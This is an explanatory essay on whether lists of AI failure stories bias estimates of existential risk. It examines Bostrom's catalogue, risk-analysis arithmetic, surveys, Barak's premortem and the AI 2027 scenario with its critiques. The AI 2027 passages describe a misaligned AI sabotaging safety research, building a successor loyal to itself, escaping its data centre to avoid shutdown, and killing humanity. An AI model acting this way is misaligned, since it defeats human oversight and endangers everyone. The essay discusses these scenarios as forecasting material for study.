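# Does listing the ways AI could go wrong bias estimates of AI risk?

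## What it means for a list of failure stories to bias a risk estimate

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence often write accounts of how its development could end in disaster and compile them into lists. Many of them also estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Making the lists might bias these estimates, either upward or downward.

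Lists of possible disasters are older than today's AI systems. In an early example, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) catalogued *existential catastrophes*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He sorted them into four groups. The largest group covers sudden extinctions, and its eleven entries are in rough order of how probable he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) fourth, and an asteroid or comet tenth. The seventh entry is "something unforeseen", which Bostrom included because he thought nobody could safely assume that people had already imagined every serious danger. He repeated that entry at the end of each of the other three groups.

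Bostrom explained that one can estimate the chance of success directly from such a list by giving each way of failing a probability, adding these up and subtracting the sum from one. He also wanted indirect evidence, which needs fewer guesses about particular technologies. One such argument starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, and if humanity has not already passed that obstacle, it lies ahead. He also considered the psychology of risk, including the appeal of scenarios that make a good story, and judged the data on biases in risk estimation ambiguous. He concluded that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% would be a mistake, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

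Bostrom's 25% covers every cause, not just AI, and he gave no date for it. He also published no probability for any single entry, so readers can't tell how much of the figure came from the list, how much from the indirect arguments, and how much from his judgment of how to weigh the two.

Estimates for AI alone are no easier to trace. People in the field informally call someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their *P(doom)*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the ways it could happen and then gives the numbers, as Bostrom's paper does. It quotes 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called such estimates wild guesses. It adds that "doom" means literal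 extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society to others, so two people with different numbers may not disagree.

### Stories, lists and probabilities

A *failure story* describes a course of events that ends in an AI catastrophe. In a very short one from Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In a *success story*, humanity comes through the development of advanced AI well. In a *survival story*, a term from *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), humanity merely escapes catastrophe.

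All of these are *scenarios*, descriptions of possible futures, and a scenario need not have a probability. The UN climate panel, the IPCC (2007), describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods" and uses the word *forecast* only for statements about which outcomes are most likely. In risk engineering, however, probability is part of the definition of risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. A recent Hoover Institution guide to risk analysis still cites that definition. Without the probabilities, the set becomes what Kaplan and Garrick would call a list of hazards. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

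A single failure story is a *conjunction* of steps that must all happen, so it can be no more probable than its least probable step. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe one such story, in which an AI-related hazard has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, intervention fails, the damage reaches the scale of civilisation, and recovery fails too. They write that each step needs its own argument and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole. A list of stories is a *disjunction*, because only one of them has to come true, so the total probability is at least as large as that of the most likely story.

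Adding up the probabilities of the entries in a list gives the right total only if no two entries overlap and the list is *exhaustive*, meaning that it includes every way the outcome could happen. Kaplan and Garrick asked for categories that exclude one another, but lists of AI catastrophes rarely have them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and warn that these endpoints can overlap. Bostrom listed malicious and accidental misuse of nanotechnology separately, though he conceded that the line between them can blur.

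Making the list exhaustive is even harder. The standard fix is to add a *catch-all*, an entry for every possibility not listed. Kaplan and Garrick proposed one in answer to critics of a 1975 American study of reactor accidents, who worried about accidents nobody had thought of. They estimated the category's probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Their evidence was that no unlisted accident had happened in all the years reactors had run, since any that had would be on the list. This works tolerably well for reactors, which have operating records. Systems powerful enough to end humanity have none, so an uneventful past is much weaker evidence about them. Bostrom gave another reason for caution, which is that people can only look back from a world where extinction has not happened.

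It is also possible to build a list by division, so that nothing can fall outside it. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents an online tree that splits possible worlds again and again into A and not-A. Either AI makes the catastrophe more likely or it does not; either most of the danger comes from one AI or it comes from several. Users set the probabilities themselves, and at each split the tree combines them by the rule

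P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not-A) × P(E | not-A)

where E is the catastrophe and P(E | A) is its probability in worlds where A holds. This leaves no gaps and counts nothing twice. But the branches are broad, and the stories nobody has thought of are now somewhere inside them, where each user has to remember to allow for them.

*Coherent* probabilities obey the rules of probability. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 10% and extinction from any cause at 8% is incoherent. *Calibrated* probabilities match how often things happen, so about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% occur. We can check whether estimates of extinction risk are coherent, but not whether they are calibrated, because no one would survive an extinction to record it.

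### Planning with a list and estimating from one

Bostrom compiled his list to see what could go wrong, so that people could work out how to prevent it. He remarked in a footnote that nanotechnology could also do enormous good, but he was not studying its benefits. One-sidedness does little harm when a list is used for *planning*. An engineer deciding which valves to reinforce does not need a record of the days when nothing leaked. Overlapping entries only add some repetition, and a far-fetched entry wastes a little attention. Sienicki and Sienicki stay within this use. They examine which barriers would have to fail, and they expressly decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

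Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a list of failure stories requires giving each story a probability, subtracting the overlaps, and accounting for failures the list leaves out. In Bostrom's direct method, the chance of success is whatever remains after the failures are subtracted, so a list with no success stories can still give the right chance of success if each failure has the right probability. Any bias would come from how people judge those probabilities. A failure stops short of catastrophe if somebody notices in time or a safeguard holds, and someone who has read ten accounts of safeguards failing and none of safeguards holding may misjudge how often they hold.

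Planning can also change the risk being estimated. Kaplan and Garrick counted simple awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less dangerous to a driver who knows it is there. A widely read failure story may likewise make the failure it describes less likely, so anyone estimating the risk has to decide whether to account for the precautions people take in response.

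Herrington's project shows that listing failures can help with planning without clearly improving a risk estimate. While building the tree, the team realised they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want the disaster it caused. They then considered powerful AIs that have broadly the right goals but make mistakes, and came to think such scenarios significantly more likely than before. This helped with planning because the team found a danger they had neglected. But they may have raised the probability because they were correcting an omission or because they had just spent time thinking about the danger, and the increase alone doesn't show which.

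### Adding up the errors

*Bias* means error in a consistent direction, so disagreement alone is not a sign of it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared 241 language models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8%. The researchers' answers could be scattered around the right one, while the models' answers, which Kauk thinks probably echo human writing and published polls, could all err in the same direction.

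Kauk's prompt also asked each model to choose the most likely cause of the catastrophe from a list of four: malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational failure and loss of control. The list had no "other" option. Kauk shuffled the order of the causes but never ran the question without them, so the results cannot show whether the list changed the risk estimate.

An estimate can be wrong only relative to a true probability, which is an awkward idea for an event that can happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at the same probability. The "true" probability can therefore mean the one that the available evidence supports, whether or not the event then happens. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time could not rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere, although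 this later turned out to be physically impossible.

With that understood, the error of someone who adds up a list has three parts:

**error in the total = inflation of the listed stories + double counting of overlaps + (catch-all estimate − true probability of unlisted failures)**

Inflation is the sum of the stories' judged probabilities minus the sum of their true probabilities, and it is negative if people judge the stories too unlikely overall. Double counting is the sum of the true probabilities minus the chance that at least one story happens, so it can never be negative. The part in brackets is negative whenever the catch-all is too small, and leaving out the catch-all has the same effect as setting it to zero.

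Suppose three failure stories have true probabilities of 4%, 3% and 2%. These sum to 9%, but the stories overlap a little, so the probability that at least one occurs is 8%. Unlisted failures add 5 points, for a true total of 13%. Now suppose someone judges the stories at 6%, 5% and 4%, adds them up and includes no catch-all for unlisted failures. Their estimate is 15%, which is two points too high. Inflated judgments add 6 points and double counting adds 1, while omitting the catch-all subtracts 5. With half the inflation, the estimate would be 12%, one point too low.

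| How the person estimates (true total 13%) | Inflation | Double counting | Catch-all minus unlisted | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories at 6, 5 and 4%, no catch-all | +6 | +1 | −5 | 15% | +2 |
| Half the inflation, no catch-all | +3 | +1 | −5 | 12% | −1 |
| Every story judged correctly, no catch-all | 0 | +1 | −5 | 9% | −4 |
| Stories at 6, 5 and 4%, correct catch-all | +6 | +1 | 0 | 20% | +7 |

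The worst estimate in the table comes from the person who remembered the catch-all and estimated it exactly right, because omitting it would have offset the inflation elsewhere in the list. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how large the omission and the inflation are when real people judge real lists, which is an empirical question.

Some people think the main bias comes from leaving out a catch-all for possibilities nobody listed. The forum essay *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* calls it "exhaustive free association" when people rule out A, B, C and D, fail to think of anything else, and conclude that there is nothing else. In one of its examples, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons as ways for an AI to kill everyone, found none of them likely to succeed, and settled on a risk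 that the author remembers as under 1%. A participant in the forecasting tournament replied that most of them had made no such list, but had tried to imagine how AI could become powerful enough for the question to arise and had mostly come up with nothing. So the example is poor evidence of what the superforecasters did. On either account, they gave very little weight to possibilities they hadn't imagined. Whether their estimate was too low depends on how probable those possibilities were, which nobody has measured.

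The errors in the table are also small compared with the imprecision of real estimates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a probability of existential catastrophe for each of a range of causes. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he asked readers to treat these figures as indicating only the right order of magnitude. At that level of precision, an error of two percentage points in a total of 13% would be negligible, but adding six points to a true total of 1% would not.

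The parts also change as a list grows. Suppose the person who said 12% is given a fourth story that overlaps with none of the others and accounts for 2 of the 5 points of unlisted risk. Even if the person judges the new story correctly, the estimate rises to 14%. The true total is still 13%, so adding the story has turned an underestimate into an overestimate.

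## How AI scenarios are produced and selected

Whether a list of failure stories pushes an estimate up or down depends partly on which stories are in it, and AI researchers have no agreed procedure for choosing them. CFG, a European think tank that has its own AI scenarios, cites a literature review which found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standard frameworks. Some researchers sort known dangers into categories, some assume a catastrophe and work back to its causes, and some start in the present and write forward month by month. All of them have to leave out most of what could happen, since a scenario with twelve features and four possibilities for each has 4¹², or about 17 million, versions.

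### Sorting the dangers people already know

A *taxonomy* divides risks into categories. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends taxonomies to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Some taxonomies start from a concept. A common one divides risks by whether anybody intended the harm, which gives misuse, accidents, and "structural" risks that arise from economic or political pressures. An empty category can prompt people to look for a danger they had missed. Other taxonomies start from collected cases. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people tend to sort stories that have already been written, and their categories reflect the earlier writers' choices.

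In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance about which AI failure stories were most plausible. They picked the five stories that had been most prominent in earlier discussion, three of which involved powerful AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future. Of the 135 researchers surveyed, 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divided 100% probability among the five stories and a sixth option, "other scenarios".

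The sixth option had the highest median, at 20%, while the medians for the five named stories lay between 10 and 12.5%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. So the best-known stories left out much of what these researchers thought could go wrong. Kauk's question to language models could not have revealed such a gap because it offered no "other" option.

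The similar medians also hid strong disagreement. Among respondents, 77% gave at least one named story a probability of 5% or less, yet every story had someone who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The stories could overlap, and the definition of a catastrophe due to AI was so broad that it technically included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The survey's authors conceded that respondents may not have read it that way.

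The survey's respondents assumed a catastrophe and estimated each scenario's share of the probability, so their answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the total risk at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could have given identical answers.

### Working back from an assumed failure

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He asked readers to imagine that, within a decade or so, the arrival of AGI had gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and then looked for ways it could have happened. This is close to a premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. Engineers use a similar technique, the *fishbone method*, which Koessler and Schuett also recommend. They draw a diagram that traces a risk back to its sources, asking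 "why?" or "how might that occur?" at each point.

Barak arrived at five overlapping families of scenarios. People could use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could disempower people or harm them on a large scale. A few people could use AI to take control of a democracy, or authoritarian countries could use it to gain power over democratic ones. The last family is a catch-all he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine and no single cause explains the result. He guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be in this way. Like the survey's typical respondent, he gives the most weight to the least specific category.

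Barak's definition of failure shaped the list. Someone who counted only human extinction as failure would drop much of it, and someone in another country might not include American decline. Barak explained that he lives in the United States and that a catastrophe there would probably affect the whole world. Someone explaining a disaster that is assumed to have happened also doesn't have to ask what might have averted it. Despite the list, Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good.

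He wanted several scenarios because a remedy for one may make another worse. His essay contains a number of such conflicts.

| Remedy | Failure it could help prevent | Failure it could make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Let only governments and trusted users have the best models | Attacks by people misusing AI | A few people gaining power over everyone else |
| Stop training new models but keep selling existing ones | Loss of control, by giving safety research time to catch up | A fiercer commercial race before the pause ends |
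| Build AI that would leak secrets to stop an abuse of power | Authoritarian government | AI making decisions that belong to people |
| Keep no records of what users ask | Mass surveillance | Undetected work on cyberweapons or bioweapons |

Barak's sketch of a hot mess shows how this could happen. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and bars new models from general release. After that, only the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies use the most advanced systems. Rumours about these systems spread, and China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first, so a ban meant to prevent another attack has made war more likely.

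A list of only misuse stories would have made that ban seem to have no downside. With a varied list, planners can check a remedy against dangers it was not designed for and notice a conflict without knowing how probable either story is. They can also look for measures that help in most of the stories. Barak's candidates include improving technical safety and giving courts, legislatures and the press access to strong AI so that they can oversee governments. Planners need probabilities when they can't avoid a conflict and have to decide which danger matters more.

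### Writing forward from the present

Koessler and Schuett describe *scenario analysis* as developing possible futures and then examining them for risks. Because the scenarios are written before anyone looks for risks, some can end well. Analysts usually begin with a few driving forces, such as the growth of computing power or rivalry between countries, but the technique gives little guidance on which to choose. Analysts who start from military rivalry will probably write more scenarios about war than those who start from medical research.

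Two other techniques in the review make some of these choices easier to see. In a *bow tie analysis*, people draw the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other, and mark the safeguards on both. The diagram therefore shows safeguards that might work, which a failure story can easily leave out. In *cross-impact analysis*, experts judge how likely various events are and how the events affect one another, and analysts can build scenarios from those judgments. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques, but warn that even all of them together are not enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

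The best-known AI scenario written forward from the present is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research, and China steals one of them. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep racing against China or slow down.

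AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. AI 2027 says that the writing was not aimed at any particular ending. It drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 *tabletop exercises*, in which a group acts out how events might unfold.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes these exercises as four-hour sessions for eight to fourteen people. Past participants have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most exercises end with superintelligence, and the AI follows human intentions in some but not others. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few exercises have escalated into a third world war.

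Every exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can outperform the best human programmers and China has already stolen it. The authors start there because they think it is the last point in the story where their predictions are anywhere near robust. The exercises can therefore show what might follow a theft and a close race, but not whether either will happen. Max Harms, who reviewed the scenario in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, urged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the exercises had ended. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety nonprofit, and Harms was not speaking for it.) These statistics would be useful, but they would describe only what these participants did from that starting point.

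The authors also published numerical forecasts, some of which shaped the story more than others. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team forecast computing power early and used that forecast in the story. To decide what Agent-4 would want, they wrote down several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalled giving it only about a 10 or 20% probability. The forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve after that, came later. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. Lifland said these forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

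Inference Magazine's critical *Review: AI 2027* said that the story reads like a "backwards rationalisation" for how a sudden leap to superintelligence could happen. Lifland's account supports a milder version of this criticism, since the plot was partly fixed before some of the forecasts were finished. The review also pointed out how much uncertainty a single storyline conceals. A story has to give one date, but Lifland's 80% confidence intervals were wide. For one of the abilities that AI would need before it could replace the best programmers, the interval for the time required ran from two weeks to 18 months. For becoming cheap and fast enough, it ran from one month to four years.

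Writing one period at a time causes a further problem. As Harms describes the method, the authors kept imagining the most plausible next step, and the result was "unrealistically smooth". Lifland explained how this can happen. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month the likeliest course is that nothing extraordinary happens, but a writer who picks that course every time will produce a very unlikely future. Over five years, the chance of at least one such event is

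1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 84%

if the months are independent. Lifland said that the team had tried to allow for this, and probably should have put in more surprises.

Harms thinks surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up, so a story without them will show AI developing too fast. Harms also thinks humanity's prospects are better if superintelligence arrives after 2030, in which case a story that is too fast also overstates the danger. However, Harms's examples of surprises include a major terrorist attack and a war over Taiwan, which would bring dangers of their own. The effect of leaving out surprises is therefore clearer for the story's dates than for the probability of catastrophe.

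### Why AI 2027 has two endings

In the "Race" ending, which the authors wrote first, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "Slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the AI Futures Project's account, outside experts join the company, catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another, and shut it down. They replace it with an AI that is still misaligned but whose reasoning people can read, and what they learn from it helps them build aligned successors. Poverty disappears, but a very small group of people controls the AIs.

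The authors wrote "Race" by following what seemed most plausible to them. For "Slowdown", they started from the same decision and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They recommend neither ending. Lifland said that writing the second ending helped them see which decisions separate success from failure. He added that with only one ending, readers might have thought the authors were more certain of disaster than they were. He sees "Slowdown" as closer to a survival story than a success story because humanity barely gets by in it.

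The team had tried to write a version with a better outcome, but abandoned it because they couldn't make it feel realistic. In that version, both the American and the Chinese projects stop when they find strong evidence of misalignment. They sign a treaty to pause and take one to twenty years to solve the problem. Lifland took the difficulty of writing this version as a sign of how hard it would be to get the international politics right. The difficulty is some evidence of that, but it also reflects what four authors were able to imagine.

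The two endings of "AI 2027" are not necessarily equally likely, and they do not cover all the possibilities. Both follow from the same decision in October 2027, after the theft, the race and the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned. Neither covers a future in which AI progress stalls in 2026, or one in which ordinary training gives AI the right goals. The authors also did not consider everything in "Race" more likely than not. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. He thinks an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive. Someone who reads the ending as a forecast of extinction would therefore be more confident about that step than its authors were.

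Harms considers "Race" the only realistic path of the two and calls "Slowdown" an "exercise in hope". One reason Harms gives is that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, foreseen that the committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre as a precaution. Harms also doubts that national leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in "Slowdown", and expects that a country that stopped would soon fall behind its rivals. The authors accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that "Slowdown" makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and Lifland agreed that humanity is luckier in that scenario than it has any right to expect.

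Harms rejects "Slowdown" but still sees a possibility that neither it nor "Race" describes, in which humanity reaches 2050 without having handed the planet over to AI or suffered some other huge disaster. Harms considers this unlikely, but thinks humanity would probably be safe if it happened.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presented it as a proposal, not a prediction. Someone compiling a list of AI forecasts could therefore reasonably leave out *Plan A*, the group's fullest story of success, but include its main story of catastrophe, which is a forecast.

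### Whether the defenders get the same technology

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in AI 2027 gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He wrote that a world that can do this should also be able to protect itself from a virus.

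Buterin roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Multiplied together, these reduce transmission 18-fold. A virus that would have passed from each infected person to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average, and die out. Buterin argued that a substantial risk of failure might deter a superintelligence from attacking at all, not that people would win a war against it. He said his argument holds only if the leading AI does not control local security forces everywhere, cannot hack every defence at once, and has not persuaded people that they don't need defending.

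Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the "Race" ending nobody has a trustworthy AI to build these defences with. The first superintelligences are misaligned, and they use their lead to stop rivals from appearing. He added that they could visibly fund some defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested that OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare its answer with a list from human experts. If the AI had left out a good idea, they would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that some employees might conclude that the AI was evil but would not convince enough colleagues. He compared them to the public today, which does not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but is not demanding reforms to how the company is run.

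He conceded that reality would probably be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and said the authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the defences and when.

The disagreement depends on whether anyone outside the leading project has a powerful AI that is on humanity's side. *AI 2027* largely settles this long before the bioweapon appears, because it follows one fictional company, chosen to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. Harms expects the leading companies to stay much closer together. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that the story erases OpenAI's competitors and gives only American AI a chance of being aligned, which makes it seem vital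 that America builds powerful AI first. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to put that company more than three months behind.

Limiting the number of companies early in the story, a choice made for simplicity, helps determine whether anyone can resist at the end. Adding more companies would change the outcome less than the critics suppose if Kokotajlo is right about how much companies must give up to align their AIs. If he is wrong, "Race" leaves out one of the main ways the catastrophe could be avoided.

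### Which scenarios people read and repeat

Selection continues after publication. AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks, and Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read it. Lifland said the response was far larger than the authors had expected, at about the 90th percentile of their predictions. They chose a story format partly because stories feel more real to a wide audience than abstract arguments. Lifland thought Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a lot to its success.

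These figures don't show that readers prefer catastrophe. Both endings were on the same website, so we can't tell from the number of visitors which ending appealed to them more. Lifland thought the title led many people to focus on the date. Harms complained that coverage gave little prominence to the prediction that everyone could soon be dead. Both are the impressions of people close to the debate, but they suggest that people didn't always repeat the most frightening part of the story. A better test would compare failure and success stories of similar length and quality, released with similar publicity.

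There is even less evidence about funding. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, without requiring a bad ending. That could have widened the range of published scenarios, but Lifland said the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. Detailed scenarios are expensive to produce. AI 2027 took more than a year, with three people eventually working on it full-time, and few critics have that much time to write a reply. A group that can pay for the work may therefore have its scenario repeated for years without an equally detailed alternative, whether or not its conclusions are right.

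Repetition can also put a story on other people's lists. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose five scenarios because they were prominent, and when Barak described loss of control in 2026, he used two well-known stories, one of them AI 2027. But people can still lower the probability they give to a well-known story. In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents said that since entering the field they had lowered their probability for the scenario most people remember from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They may have come to find it less plausible, or they may have heard other stories since then and moved some of the probability to those.

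## Why failure is easier to specify than success

AI 2027 abandoned its most hopeful ending, and other people also find success stories hard to write. This may be because success is harder to describe than failure, or because it is less likely. These explanations are easy to confuse, but a good outcome can be both likely and hard to describe. Almost every flight lands safely, for example, even though describing a crash takes one sentence and explaining how a plane stays in the air takes some physics.

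### What a success story has to explain

A failure story can end with a single event, such as a virus killing everyone, because nothing that happens later can change the outcome. A success story has no such endpoint, since even if people still control their AI systems in 2035, a reader can ask about 2036, a rival country, or the next, more capable system.

The difference is smaller for catastrophes that leave people alive. A writer describing a permanent world dictatorship has to explain why nobody ever overthrows it, which is as hard as explaining why a good government lasts. A writer describing humanity's survival also has to explain why it lasts, but doesn't have to say what a good future would be like.

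Describing an appealing future is hard. For *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky collected descriptions of ideal societies, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. None reached an average of 4 out of 5. He thinks such descriptions tend to sound dull because they contain no conflict, and homogeneous because a writer can't easily show many people living in very different ways. He thinks they also tend to sound alien, because people value things about their present lives that they would struggle to name. In the novel *Walden Two*, people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thought almost every sentence in a summary of the book described an improvement on life today, but he still imagined fake smiles and pressure not to complain.

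The description that scored best in his survey contained little about daily life and a lot about freedom. This avoids telling readers how to live, but leaves them with little to picture. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes a similar problem in *Actually possible*. Detailed utopias look like slightly altered versions of the present, while utopias beyond our understanding have little emotional appeal.

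Karnofsky concluded that the idea of a very good future is sound but that describing one is difficult. He suspects that most people living a thousand years ago would have found a description of today's world horrible, although he believes life is probably much better now. His survey measured how much people liked each future, so the low scores are not evidence that good futures are unlikely.

Readers also tend to hold a success story to a higher standard than a failure story because they read it as a plan. A good plan has to survive any attack a clever opponent might think of, whereas a failure story only has to be possible. If both are forecasts, this is unfair, because each describes one of many possible courses of events, and a weak step in either shows only that things might go differently.

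### Does success or catastrophe need more to go right?

The probability of success depends on how many of its conditions must hold. Suppose success has four independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. If it needs all four, its probability is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of failure. If any one is enough, failure happens only when none of the four holds. The probability of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so failure is more than 3,000 times as likely when success needs all four conditions as when it needs only one.

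There are also cases in between. Humanity might have two separate routes to success, each with four conditions of its own.

| What success requires | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 66% | 34% |
| All four conditions on either of two independent routes | 88% | 12% |
| Any one of four conditions | 99.99% | 0.01% |

A writer describing one of the two routes would write the same story as a writer who believed there was only one. Both would have to explain four things going right, and both might find that difficult, so the difficulty is not evidence of whether a second route exists.

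People who disagree about AI risk often differ, without noticing, about which outcome depends on a long chain of events. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Rob Bensinger, 2023) quotes a listener's comment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The listener thought Patel saw human extinction as the end of a long chain of events, any of which might fail to happen, while Yudkowsky saw survival that way and expected most paths to end in extinction. Each therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. This also explains why Yudkowsky could be confident about the outcome without predicting the steps leading to it.

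### Soares's case that ruin is the default

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares of MIRI describes what he thinks has to go right for humanity to survive, assuming people will have to align AGI under some time pressure. He lists three requirements, each with several parts.

1. The world has to allow a rescue. There must be some way of using early AGI that stops the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. The organisation needs time to build and align its system, so it must either be years ahead or have unusually cautious competitors. Governments must not get in the way.
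2. Researchers have to solve alignment in time. They must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to deal with it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Unless they can build on one another's work, they will need a great deal of time.
3. The organisation that builds AGI has to behave well. Its managers must distinguish real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and its staff must notice warning signs. Nobody may leak the technology or leave with it to start a rival project.

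Soares thinks that humanity needs nearly all of this at once, and he puts the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. That figure covers only misaligned AI, not misuse, because he expects anyone who had managed everything on the list to handle misuse fairly well. He concedes that some conditions can make up for others. For example, a very good technical solution might reduce the need for international coordination. People might also avoid the problem, for instance by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI.

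Soares acknowledges that multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low an answer, because the conditions are correlated. A civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. Ten independent conditions with a 50% chance each would all hold only 0.1% of the time, but if they always held or failed together, the chance would be 50%. Still, he thinks humanity is not very competent, and cites the American response to COVID-19, in which the federal government at first banned private testing and advised people not to use protective equipment.

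He adds that no list of problems, however long, can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This is strictly true only if a competent humanity would solve every problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, that a competent humanity would have a 95% chance of solving each problem, and that an incompetent one would have no chance of survival. With ten problems, the chance of survival is 10% × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6%. Doubling the list to twenty lowers it to 3.6%, while halving the chance of competence would lower it to 3%. The 90% figure therefore depends more on Soares's low opinion of human institutions than on the length of his list, and one pandemic is limited evidence for that opinion.

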